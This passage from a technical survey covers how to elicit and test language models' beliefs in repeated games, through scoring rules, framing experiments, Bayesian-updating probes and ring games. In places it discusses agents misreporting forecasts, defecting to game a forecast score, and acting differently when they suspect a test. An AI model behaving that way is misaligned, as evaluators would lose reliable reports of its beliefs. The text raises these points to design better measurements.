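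A developer could train a model to minimise its Brier loss, but training would change the model, so its new answers can't reveal what the original believed. A tester could instead add the forecast score to the game points that the prompt tells the model to maximise. If the model follows its instructions, the score then influences its forecasts. But this also changes the game, because the partner's next move depends on the agent's earlier moves. Suppose the agent thinks that its partner cooperates with probability 0.7 until someone defects, and never afterwards. If the agent keeps cooperating, it expects a forecast loss of 0.21 in the next round. If it defects once, it expects no forecast loss in later rounds, because it is certain that its partner will defect. If forecasts carry enough weight in the total score, the agent has a reason to defect just to make its partner predictable.

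An agent may also misreport its beliefs because others can see the report. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that earns a payment when someone delegates a task to it, so overstating its confidence can raise its earnings now but damage its reputation later. In a repeated dilemma, an agent might state a high forecast to reassure a partner that can read it. The instructions for human participants promise privacy, which removes this motive for people who believe the promise. A tester can make the same promise to a model, but has no simple way to check whether it has any effect.

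Even if the model is indifferent to its Brier score, testers can average the score over many rounds to measure how accurate the forecasts were. But an agent can faithfully report an inaccurate belief, so a bad average is not evidence of misreporting.

### Scoring a second-order report

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a proper scoring rule needs both the reported distribution and the true outcome. When an agent forecasts its partner's next move, the tester sees the outcome as soon as the partner moves. But when the agent reports a second-order belief, the outcome is the partner's own forecast of the agent's cooperation. Nobody observes that forecast directly, so the tester needs a stand-in for it.

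The form of the question also matters when measuring second-order beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks its partner's forecast is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and must report a single number that will be scored by squared error. Its expected loss is lowest if it reports the mean, 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for reporting 0.8. The scoring rule therefore rewards the agent for reporting its mean honestly, but the mean alone is not enough to test a second-order belief against a first-order one.

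To test hierarchical coherence, the tester has to score a joint distribution over moves and forecasts. The quadratic score can do this by summing the squared errors over all the rows. The agent in the earlier example gave its three rows probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If it reports these honestly, its expected loss is 0.62, compared with 1.00 if it puts all the probability on the first row. To compute the loss, the tester has to know which row came true, which requires the partner's forecast as well as its move.

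A tester can get the partner's forecast by asking it how likely the agent is to cooperate, then score the agent's guess of that forecast against the partner's answer. This works for any partner that can answer questions, including another language model. However, the score measures how well the agent predicts the partner's report, which may differ from what the partner believes. If the partner believes the probability is 0.8 but reports 0.6, an agent that correctly guesses 0.8 loses points.

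Two copies of the same model can get excellent scores for predicting each other's forecasts without using any information about each other. If the model tends to answer 0.7 to any question about cooperation, both copies will give 0.7 and their answers will match. A tester can check for this by using histories that should produce very different forecasts, or by pairing different models.

Economists have studied peer prediction, in which rules score one agent's report by how well it predicts another's. Bergemann and colleagues use such rules in their theory of how to control AI agents. Their procedure works without a common prior, but the designer must know what each type believes about the others, which is what a tester wants to find out. Bergemann and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which scoring rules elicited truthful reports from language models, but that result assumes a common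 prior.

The other way is to replace the partner with a program whose forecast the tester can read. The program might estimate the agent's chance of cooperating as the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent cooperated, so eight cooperative moves give a forecast of exactly 0.8. The tester can then score the agent's guess of that forecast against a known value. This is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a partner reporting its forecast honestly.

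This method has a weakness too, because the program's number is a belief only in the sense that the researchers define it as one. An agent that knows the rule can find the answer by counting its own moves, without thinking of its partner as expecting anything. If the agent doesn't know the rule, it may reasonably guess 0.95 because its last six moves were all cooperative. It then gets a worse score for not guessing the programmer's formula, though its reasoning would have suited many other partners. For a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, the question of what the partner expects has no right answer, since tit-for-tat makes no forecast.

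Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, ran into a similar problem with first-order beliefs. They had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against programs with fixed strategies and rate each opponent on several traits. They compared how the models ranked the opponents, because the absolute ratings had no common scale. The models soon agreed with the reference on aggressiveness, which shows directly in the betting. They diverged from one another on risk tolerance, apparently because they interpreted risk differently. Even complete knowledge of a program gives the tester a right answer only if the agent and the tester interpret the question the same way.

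### Sixteen ways of asking for one belief

Scoring rules address accuracy and honesty, but not framing stability. The broadest test of framing stability among the studies described here is Smolin and Wilder's experiment of September 2026. They used nine models: Gemma 3 in sizes 4B, 12B and 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model faced 500 cases in each of three domains, and every case contained one unknown with a yes-or-no answer:

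- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, is a werewolf;
- whether one version of a social-science experiment produced a higher average outcome than another.

For each case, the model had to give 16 outputs. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices on five-point scales, one in words and one in ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came with no further instructions, and the other 12 formed four sets of three, with each set describing the same decision problem in three ways. In one set, the first version was an instruction to act if the probability was at least 33.3 per cent, the second was a statement that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third was a bet that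 won two points or lost one. An agent that maximises expected value acts on the same threshold in all three. The other sets used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent in the same way.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to all the answers about a case. For a decision, the log-odds of choosing "yes" are α + β × log-odds(z), where log-odds(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). α and β can differ between prompts but not between cases, and β must be positive, so a higher belief z always makes "yes" more likely. The stated probability varies around z. In this statistical model, the answers about a case are related only through z, so the model will predict them badly if they are related in some other way.

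They estimated α and β on one group of cases and made predictions for another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgements. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. The most capable models reached about 0.8 to 0.95, and the weaker ones did much worse. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions. The analysis kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable, so the weak models' results come from a selected set of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B in Werewolf, that set was 63 per cent of the cases.

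Smolin and Wilder used the same design to test how well a stated probability measures a belief. They inferred z from the stated probability alone and compared the resulting predictions with those based on all the other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance. Because 15 further questions add little, this result supports asking capable models directly, at least about facts. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries.

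This tests framing stability because the facts of a case stay the same while the form of the question changes. High concordance is not quite enough to pass, because concordance measures only the order of the cases. A model could rank all patients identically under every framing and still require a much higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend a screening. Weaker models often showed similar shifts in their thresholds, but GPT-5.6 Terra largely did not. The shift does not by itself prove that the weaker models' beliefs were unstable, because caution about bets could also raise the threshold.

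The results concern beliefs about facts, not belief hierarchies. Even the Werewolf question is about a player's role rather than what that player expects others to do. A possible adaptation would use "your partner will cooperate in the next round" as the unknown, to test whether a first-order belief in a dilemma stays stable when the framing changes.

### When the question changes the play

Akata and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This led it to alternate with its partner in the coordination game, and it also changed its play with human partners. In the human experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of the coordination game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma, some against ordinary GPT-4 and others against the version that predicted first. Prediction raised the rate of successful coordination, slightly raised mutual cooperation in the prisoner's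 dilemma, and made people more likely to think they were playing another person. The prompts also had GPT-4 reason about its prediction, so part of the effect may come from the extra reasoning rather than the prediction itself. Newer models that reason before every move may already make such predictions without being asked, so the effect on them could be smaller.

A model's written beliefs can influence its later play if they stay in its prompt. Wang and colleagues kept each agent's ratings of its opponents in its prompt at every decision. When they changed one rating and nothing else, the agent's action changed in about a quarter of cases, usually in the direction the new rating would suggest. So if a tester leaves elicited beliefs in the conversation and the model's later moves match them, leaving them there may have caused the match.

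Asking people about their beliefs can change what they do next, and they can't forget the question. With a language model, the tester can avoid this problem by asking the question in a separate copy of the conversation. At the chosen round, the tester saves the complete text, including the rules and the history. One copy receives the usual request for a move and continues the game. Another receives the question about beliefs, and the tester records the answer and discards that copy. The copy that continues the game never sees the question, so the question cannot affect its moves.

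If the agent reasons before it moves, the copy should be made after the reasoning, because a fresh round of reasoning may lead to a different belief. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 by generating five reasoning texts for each case and asking for a probability five times after each text. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the reasoning texts. The copy should also be made before the move, because the model may afterward adjust its stated belief to justify the move.

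Questioning a copy of the model keeps the question from affecting play, but the question can still affect the belief being measured. It may prompt the copy to reason about its partner when the playing copy never does. The answer can also depend on the role the copy is given. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict moves in the coordination game as an outside observer, it predicted the alternation correctly from round three, two rounds earlier than it had as a player. The tester should therefore keep the copy in the role of the player whose belief is being measured.

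Copying also does not help if the model suspects a test. A prompt with a payoff table and an unnamed "other player" looks like an experiment, and every copy contains that prompt. An agent that recognises the setting may conclude that its partner is a short program, or that researchers are watching for cooperation. Its forecast may then be honest but differ from the one it would give for a partner with something at stake. The question can also raise the suspicion itself, since a request for probabilities in the middle of a game is unusual. The questioned copy and the playing copy then have different beliefs about who they are playing.

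A tester can check for this by asking another copy of the model what it thinks its partner is, and by repeating the game in a more natural setting. Sobotka and colleagues presented their repeated games as financial decisions, and their findings about probes and stated beliefs still held. Those findings are therefore less likely to have depended on the bare wording of a game, but a model may recognise a financial story as a test too.

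## How beliefs should change as a game unfolds

A stated forecast or a probe reading gives an agent's belief at one point in the game. To test dynamic coherence, a researcher takes readings before and after a move and checks whether the belief changed as Bayes' rule requires. Calculating the required change involves an assumption about how the partner behaves.

### An update in three moves

Suppose an agent initially thinks its partner is equally likely to be reliable, cooperating in each round with probability 0.8, or unreliable, cooperating with probability 0.3. After each move, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by the probability that a reliable partner would make that move, divided by the probability that an unreliable one would. Cooperation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and defection multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

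| Partner's moves so far | Odds on reliable | Probability of reliable | Forecast of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Cooperate | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 7.11 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The forecast in the last column is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, weighted by the probability of each kind of partner. The defection outweighs one cooperative move but not two, so the agent ends up more trusting than it began.

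The order of the moves makes no difference here, given the assumption that the partner neither changes nor reacts to what the agent does. A partner that defected first and then cooperated twice would also leave the odds at 2.03. If the agent had defected in round two and thought its partner might retaliate, the partner's defection in round three would be much weaker evidence about the partner's reliability.

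### Histories the player had ruled out

Bayes' rule divides by the probability the player assigned to what it then observed, so the rule is undefined when that probability is zero. Suppose an agent is certain that its partner plays tit-for-tat. Both cooperate for two rounds, and then the partner defects. A tit-for-tat player would not defect there, so the agent had assigned the defection zero probability and cannot use Bayes' rule to update its belief.

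A theory of sequential games must specify what agents would believe at unexpected histories, even if sensible agents are never certain and no surprise ever occurs. For example, an agent that cooperates for fear of punishment relies on a belief about what would happen if it defected, and its own cooperation prevents that history from occurring. Whether its partner would punish it depends on what the partner would believe after the defection.

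Game theorists therefore give each player a conditional probability system, which specifies in advance what the player would believe at every history. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) defines this system by three conditions. In these conditions, μ(A | B) is the probability the player assigns to A after learning B, where B is the set of the opponent's strategies and types that could have led to the current history.

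1. μ(B | B) = 1, so the player believes what it has observed.
2. For each B, μ(· | B) is an ordinary probability distribution.
3. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then μ(A | B) × μ(B | C) = μ(A | C).

The third condition is Bayes' rule in a form that avoids division. It fixes the new belief completely when μ(B | C) is positive. When μ(B | C) is zero, both sides are zero, so the new belief can be anything compatible with B. For instance, the agent whose supposed tit-for-tat partner defected may switch to a probability of 0.9 that the partner is the reliable kind described above and 0.1 that it is the unreliable kind. From then on Bayes' rule applies again, and if the partner cooperates in the next round, the probability of the reliable kind must rise to 0.96.

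Battigalli and Siniscalchi had already extended Mertens and Zamir's construction to such systems in a 1999 paper. In their model, a type fixes a belief about the opponent's strategy and type at every history, so it describes a belief hierarchy for each point the game might reach, including those the player expects it never to reach.

### A surprising move read as deliberate

A conditional probability system does not determine what a player should believe after a surprise, and game theorists have proposed principles for choosing that belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi illustrate their principle with a coordination game that one player can decline to enter. The payoffs below have the same structure as their example. Ann can stay at home and get 2 points. If she goes out, she and Bob each choose the theatre or the cinema without consulting each other. Ann's points come first in each cell.

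| | Bob: theatre | Bob: cinema |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: theatre** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: cinema** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Bob plans to go to the cinema and thinks Ann expects this. Going out could then earn her at most 1 point, so he is certain that she will stay at home, but she goes out.

If Bob thinks Ann went out by mistake, he learns nothing about where she is heading, and he may as well keep to the cinema. But he can also treat her move as deliberate. Going out and then choosing the cinema earns Ann at most 1 point, which is less than she was sure of getting at home. So if she is rational, she must be going to the theatre, and Bob does better to go there too. If Ann foresees this reasoning, she goes out and gets 3 points. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, because Bob infers her later move from her earlier one.

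Bob's second reading relies on strong belief. A player strongly believes something if the player is certain of it at the start and remains certain at every history that does not contradict it. Ann's going out does not contradict her rationality, so if Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he has to look for a reading on which she is. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that certainty at the start is not enough, because Ann may stay at home even if both players are rational, both are initially certain of this, both are initially certain of each other's certainty, and so on. In that case Bob would stop believing that she is rational as soon as she went out, and she stays at home because he plans to go to the cinema.

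Bob cannot strongly believe both of his initial opinions, that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose the cinema. Each is compatible with her going out, but together they are not, so when she goes out he has to abandon one, and the probability axioms don't determine which. Battigalli's best-rationalization principle settles such cases by requiring a player to attribute to the opponent the highest degree of strategic sophistication that the evidence still allows. The lowest degree is rationality alone. The next adds strong belief that the other player is rational, and higher degrees continue the pattern. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle makes strong demands on how players revise beliefs, and they do not present it as the one right form of forward induction. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, develops a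 cautious variant with non-standard probabilities, which can be infinitely small without being zero.

The best-rationalization principle also applies to a repeated dilemma with a known last round. An agent that expects its partner to follow backward induction will be surprised when the partner opens with cooperation. The partner may still be rational, because cooperating early can benefit it if the agent cooperates in return. The move is incompatible only with the assumption that the partner has reasoned all the way back from the last round and expects defection throughout. Under the principle, the agent should give up that assumption and continue to expect self-interested play, including defection at the end.

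A tester could study how beliefs change during a game more directly in a language model than in a person, because the tester can write any history into the prompt and ask what the model believes at that point. In a proposed test based on Ann and Bob's game, the tester would first ask the model in Bob's role how likely Ann is to go out, then tell a separate copy that she has gone out and ask where she is heading. If the copy answered that she is probably going to the theatre, that would fit strong belief in her rationality. A model that has read about the game in textbooks might give that answer from memory, so the tester would need unfamiliar payoffs and a new story.

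### How three models' beliefs moved

Experiments on language models have so far concentrated on ordinary updating, where every move had some chance of occurring. The most detailed is by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, whose probes the previous section described. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in a repeated two-action matrix game, the three-player poker game with one hidden card per player, and The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, does not know, and the others try to identify that player.

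The probes' advantage over the models' own answers did not extend to the secret word in The Chameleon. In the matrix game's updating test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, such as one that plays action A with probability 0.28 and one that plays it with probability 0.63. After each round, Sobotka and colleagues read the probability of each type from a probe and, separately, from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

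They compared the movement of these beliefs with the movement that Bayes' rule requires. Let bₜ(z) be the probability of type z after round t, and let aₜ be the opponent's move in that round. For two types z and z′, the observed and the required changes in log-odds are

Δₜ = log[bₜ(z)/bₜ(z′)] − log[bₜ₋₁(z)/bₜ₋₁(z′)]

Λₜ = log[P(aₜ | z)/P(aₜ | z′)].

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for round t is the Pearson correlation between Δₜ and Λₜ across all the games. Sohaib Imran and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for the probabilities of output tokens, and Sobotka and colleagues extended it to probes. In the example of the reliable and unreliable partners, Λ is 0.98 after cooperation and −1.25 after defection, using natural logarithms. An agent that always updated by half as much, 0.49 and −0.63, would still score a perfect 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. Sobotka and colleagues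 therefore also report the slope of the regression line, which would be 0.5 for this agent and 1 for a Bayesian one.

In the early rounds, the beliefs read by the probes followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the models' answers did. Both then followed it less closely. The coefficient for the probed beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, the slope started close to 1 and later fell below it, meaning the model's beliefs still moved in the right direction on the whole, but by too little.

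Sobotka and colleagues could not probe closed models, but they repeated the test on the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The coefficient and the slope also declined for these stated beliefs, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering. How far the decline persists in later models is unknown.

Some of the decline in the probed beliefs may come from measurement error. As evidence accumulates, beliefs approach 0 or 1, where log-odds are very sensitive to small errors. Misreading a probability of 0.50 as 0.51 shifts the log-odds by 0.04, but misreading 0.98 as 0.99 shifts them by 0.70. A probe of constant precision would therefore measure updates more noisily in later rounds, and noise lowers a correlation even if the model learns as well as before. A probe's training data can also bias its readings. *Bayesian Fine-tuning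 Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes trained on noise-free data gave overly sharp readings of beliefs when the evidence was noisy. Probe error is harder to use as an explanation for the decline in stated beliefs, which are measured without a trained probe.

The matrix games used for this test were also very different from a dilemma. The prompts left out the payoffs, the opponent never reacted to anything, and a program had generated both players' earlier moves. The task was like deciding which of two biased coins had produced a series of tosses. In a repeated dilemma, a partner usually behaves differently after cooperation than after defection. Sobotka and colleagues came closest to this in a condition where rounds were labelled red or blue and each type of opponent played differently in the two colours. For the larger models, probes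 identified the opponent's type with an accuracy above 0.75 without the colours, but below 0.65 with them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the colours, apparently because written reasoning let them use the extra evidence.

### First and last moves

Sobotka and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B at round 15 to recover the opponent's move in each earlier round, and counted how many passes through the data the training took. The first and last moves were the easiest to recover, taking about 20 passes, and those in the middle were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

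Nobody has yet tried this strategy on the model, and the measurement does not show that it would work. A move can be easy to read from the activations and still have little weight in the belief about the opponent. A direct test would be to rearrange the same moves and elicit the belief again. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* reports such a test outside repeated dilemmas. In two fine-tuned models, BayesLM and OracleLM, reordering the evidence had no significant effect on how far the probed beliefs were from the correct ones (p = 0.49 and 0.43). Uneven memory for moves therefore need not be a general feature of language models' beliefs, though these two models had special training that Llama 3.1 70B did not.

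### From the probed belief to the move

A correctly updated belief is of little use to an agent that does not act on it. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the probed beliefs influence a model's moves by shifting its activations towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70 per cent of matrix-game trials, the shift brought the model's move probabilities closer to those it produced when the opponent really had that strategy, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss 20B was about chance. The probed beliefs therefore have some causal influence on moves, but it is weak and unreliable.

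The models lost considerable points by not acting on their probed beliefs. In about 95 per cent of the matrix games with payoffs, the best response to the probed belief earned more than the model's own play. That percentage doesn't show how much more, since any model that gives some probability to the worse action would earn at least slightly more without it. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its probed belief would have secured 96.2 per cent of the rest. This calculation is valid here because the opponent did not react, so the best move was the one that earned the most points in the current round. In a repeated dilemma, the same calculation would favour defection in every round.

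Part of the loss came from the models' preference for certain letters. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. A also came first in the list, but the preference stayed with the letter when Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order. Writing the belief about the opponent into the prompt reduced the bias and strongly affected the models' moves, but it did not reliably increase their points. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B instead, and the models that reasoned in writing showed little bias.

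GPT-5.4 mini also came close to acting on its stated beliefs in the simplest games. A best response to those beliefs would have improved its payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of games with three, so its coherence in two-action games would have been a poor guide to its coherence in slightly larger ones.

### Poker hands and two reference posteriors

In poker, a tester has two ways to compute what a player should believe about an opponent's hand. A card-only posterior counts the hands that remain possible given the visible cards. A strategy-aware posterior also uses the opponent's bets, which requires a model of how the opponent bets with each hand. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain, 2026) compares both posteriors with 1,084 beliefs elicited from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker.

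The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior by 0.014 (95 per cent interval 0.011 to 0.017) on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. This difference is small on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, so it is only weak evidence that the model ignored the betting. The errors in the updates were much larger. The model's updates had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the required updates and were three to six times too big. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model moved its beliefs by a nearly fixed amount, however strong the evidence was.

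Sobotka and colleagues found that the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, updated its beliefs too little in the later rounds of matrix games. The two studies used different games, prompts and methods of obtaining beliefs, so their results do not contradict each other. But together they show that the model does not consistently over-react or consistently under-react to evidence.

Ilanyan and Jain also report that the model assigned "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the reference. They call this base-rate neglect, meaning that the model did not account for how common bad hands are. However, a player who thinks opponents usually fold bad hands could reasonably consider such a hand unlikely once an opponent has stayed in. The 17 per cent figure could therefore reflect either a reasoning error or a different view of the opponent, depending on which bets the model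 had seen and how it interpreted them.

### When a failed update is not incoherence

The same doubt applies to every comparison with a reference posterior. The reference combines Bayes' rule with a likelihood model, which is an assumption about how probable each move is for each kind of partner. An agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can still disagree with the reference if it makes different assumptions about its partner.

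Suppose an agent considers the same reliable and unreliable kinds of partner as before, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance after each round that its partner will switch kinds. After two cooperative moves and a defection, it gives the reliable kind a probability of 0.50 and cooperation in the next round a probability of 0.55. An agent that expects no switching would give 0.67 and 0.64. The table compares the changes in the two agents' log-odds.

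| Partner's move | No switching | 10 per cent chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperation | +0.98 | +0.98 |
| Fifth cooperation in a row | +0.98 | +0.12 |
| Defection after those five | −1.25 | −2.19 |

Measured against a reference without switching, the second agent updates perfectly at first and later seems to react less and less to cooperation. This resembles the declining slope of Llama 3.1 70B, though the agent in the table is coherent throughout. The last row shows how to distinguish an agent that expects change from one that has become insensitive to evidence. The first over-reacts to surprising moves, while the second under-reacts to all moves. A researcher could check this by computing the slope separately for moves that confirm the current belief and moves that go against it.

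If an agent expects its partner to change strategy, that would also explain the agent giving more weight to recent moves, since the partner may have switched after making the older ones. It would not explain the agent giving more weight to the first move.

How reasonable it is for an agent to reject the reference depends on what the agent knows. In Sobotka and colleagues' main matrix-game test, the prompt stated each type's probabilities, so a model that expected changes would have had to doubt its instructions. The case is less clear for the version they presented as meetings between two firms, where the coefficient also declined. Their sample prompt for that version includes a remark that firms may adapt their strategies over time. If the models' prompts included the same remark before the question about types, the models had a reason to expect changes that the reference excluded.

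For poker and The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues took the likelihoods from the language model that was playing the opponent. In poker, for example, they gave that model each possible card and recorded the probability it then assigned to the observed bet. This makes the reference accurate about the opponent, but the observing model may not know how the opponent plays. If it expected the opponent to bet like a human, its updates would differ from the reference, but that difference would not make them incoherent. The coefficient therefore measures self-consistency, as Sobotka and colleagues say it does, only if the observing model shares the reference's likelihoods.

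An agent would need strange assumptions about its partner to justify the pattern Ilanyan and Jain describe, in which beliefs move by about the same amount after strong and weak evidence. No assumptions can justify answers that conflict with them, and a tester can look for such conflicts without a reference posterior. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) takes this approach to single decisions, testing whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs of a rational agent that made the same choices.

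A test of belief updating would use the agent's own likelihoods. Before the partner moves, the tester asks the agent how likely each kind of partner is and how likely each kind is to cooperate in the next round. These answers determine what the agent should believe after either move. After the move, the tester asks what the agent now believes and compares the two. An agent that expects partners to switch kinds can still pass, provided the tester asks what kind of partner made the move, not what kind it may have become since.

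Coherence can also be checked without using types. A coherent agent's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it might hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. After cooperate, cooperate, defect, the agent in the first example gives a probability of 0.635 to cooperation in round five. This forecast rises to 0.722 if the partner cooperates in round four and falls to 0.484 if the partner defects. The agent's probabilities for those two moves are 0.635 and 0.365, so the weighted average is 0.635, which matches its current forecast. A tester could ask three separate copies of the model for their round-five forecasts, giving one the original history, one the same history plus cooperation in round four, and one the same history plus defection. An agent whose forecast would rise after either move fails the check, whatever it assumes about its partner. Both checks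 are proposals, and they would need to be repeated many times because a model's answers are noisy.

An agent can pass these tests without being a good learner. An agent that answers 0.635 in all three copies satisfies the averaging condition exactly. It is coherent if it is sure that its partner cooperates at a fixed rate of 0.635, but it will then keep forecasting 0.635 no matter how many times its partner defects.

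## Inferring higher-order beliefs from choices alone

The tests described so far obtain an agent's beliefs by asking for them or by reading its activations. Economists have also tried to infer higher-order beliefs from choices alone, which avoids having to score a second-order report against what the partner expects. But choices reveal much less than a full belief hierarchy. At best, they show whether a player acts as if it believes that others are rational, that others believe it is rational, and so on up to some order.

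### Orders of rationality and levels of reasoning

A player is first-order rational if its choice is a best response to some belief about the other players, however strange that belief is. A second-order rational player is also certain that the others are first-order rational, a third-order rational player is certain that the others are second-order rational, and so on for higher orders. As Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues explain in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2021), each order corresponds to one round of eliminating actions that aren't best responses to any belief about the other players' remaining actions.

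Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, use a guessing game. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer its number is to half of the other's. Half of the other's number is never more than 50, so a first-order rational player chooses 50 or less. A second-order rational player is certain that the other does this, and so chooses 25 or less. The limit falls to 13 at the third order, 7 at the fourth, and eventually 1.

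Level-k reasoning looks similar but adds an assumption about how a player who does not reason strategically behaves. In the guessing game, this level-0 player usually picks any number with equal probability, about 50 on average. Level 1 best responds with 25, level 2 with 12 or 13, and so on. A level-1 player's choice of 25 is within the limit for second-order rationality, even though that player thinks the other is choosing at random. Even a choice of 1 may take only one step of reasoning, if the player expects the other to choose 2.

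The level assigned to a choice depends on the assumption about level 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models play the beauty contest, in which players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The 32B version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, guessed about 44.4 at every setting for the randomness of its output. This guess is level 2 if level 0 chooses 100. If level 0 averages 50, as Teo and most other researchers assume, level 1 guesses 33.3, so the model's guess falls between level 0 and level 1.

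### Kneeland's ring games

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) measures orders of rationality without specifying what level 0 does. Four players are arranged in a ring, and each chooses one of three actions. Each player's earnings depend on its own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has one action that earns it the most whatever player 1 does.

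The experiment uses two such games. The earnings tables of players 1, 2 and 3 are the same in both, but player 4's table changes so that player 4's best action is *a* in one game and *c* in the other. Any rational player in position 4 responds to this change. A player in position 3 has a reason to respond only if it expects player 4 to choose the better action. A player in position 2 must expect player 3 to reason this way, and a player in position 1 must expect player 2 to anticipate player 3's reasoning. Every participant plays all four positions in both games, making eight choices. The table shows the pattern of choices for each order of rationality, with the action in the first game listed before the action in the second.

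| Order of rationality | Position 4 | Position 3 | Position 2 | Position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, c | no change | no change | no change |
| Second | a, c | a, b | no change | no change |
| Third | a, c | a, b | b, a | no change |
| Fourth | a, c | a, b | b, a | a, c |

The "no change" entries depend on Kneeland's exclusion restriction, the assumption that a player who does not reason as far as player 4's table does not react when that table changes. Rationality alone does not imply this. A first-order rational player in position 3 might arbitrarily choose *a* in one game and *b* in the other, since each is a best response to some belief, and would then look like a second-order rational player.

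In Kneeland's data, 93 per cent of participants were at least first-order rational, 71 per cent at least second-order, 44 per cent at least third-order and 22 per cent fourth-order. The choices of 79 of the 116 participants, listed in Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015), match one of the four patterns exactly. Because the classification allowed for mistakes, Kneeland assigned another 30 participants to an order despite choices that did not fit its pattern.

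### Orders that change with the game

Later experimenters challenged the exclusion restriction directly. In a 2016 study cited by both Chen and colleagues and Cerigioni and colleagues, Lim and Xiong had people play identical ring games more than once. More than three quarters changed at least one choice. Some of the reactions that Kneeland attributed to higher-order reasoning could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

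Cerigioni and colleagues suspect that playing the ring game also teaches people the reasoning it is meant to detect, because the chain of tables directs their attention from one player to the next. They designed an alternative, the e-ring game, in which the payoff links don't follow a single chain. The same people reached the highest order more often in the ring games than in the e-ring games, and they did better in the e-ring games if they had played the ring games first. In an earlier version of this work, the correlation between people's orders in ring games and in beauty contests was only 0.10.

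Such shifts occur partly because a player's choice reflects its opinion of the others as well as its own ability. Someone who could reason through four steps gains nothing from the fourth if the next player is likely to stop after one. Chen and colleagues tried to hold this opinion fixed by using computer partners. They told 293 students that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant did the same, and believed that every participant knew the computers' aim. In a comparison condition, the students played against choices that other students had made earlier. Nobody else's earnings depended on the students' choices in either condition, so kindness could not affect those choices.

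Students chose the equilibrium action in positions 1 to 3 more often against computers than against the recorded choices of other students, by 10 to 15 percentage points. Against computers, 38 per cent of students had the same order in the ring games and the guessing games, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the two were unrelated (p = 0.058). Against recorded choices, 41 per cent had the same order, compared with an expected 40 per cent. The evidence that computer partners reveal a stable ability is suggestive at best. But about 70 per cent of students stayed below the third order even against computers, so low expectations of other people can't explain all of the low-order play.

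Kneeland's design would transfer easily to language models. The description of the computer partners could go into the prompt almost unchanged. A tester could also check for inconsistency much better than with people, by presenting each ring game a hundred times in separate conversations and counting a reaction only if the choices differ more between the two games than between two runs of the same game.

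### Language models with a described opponent

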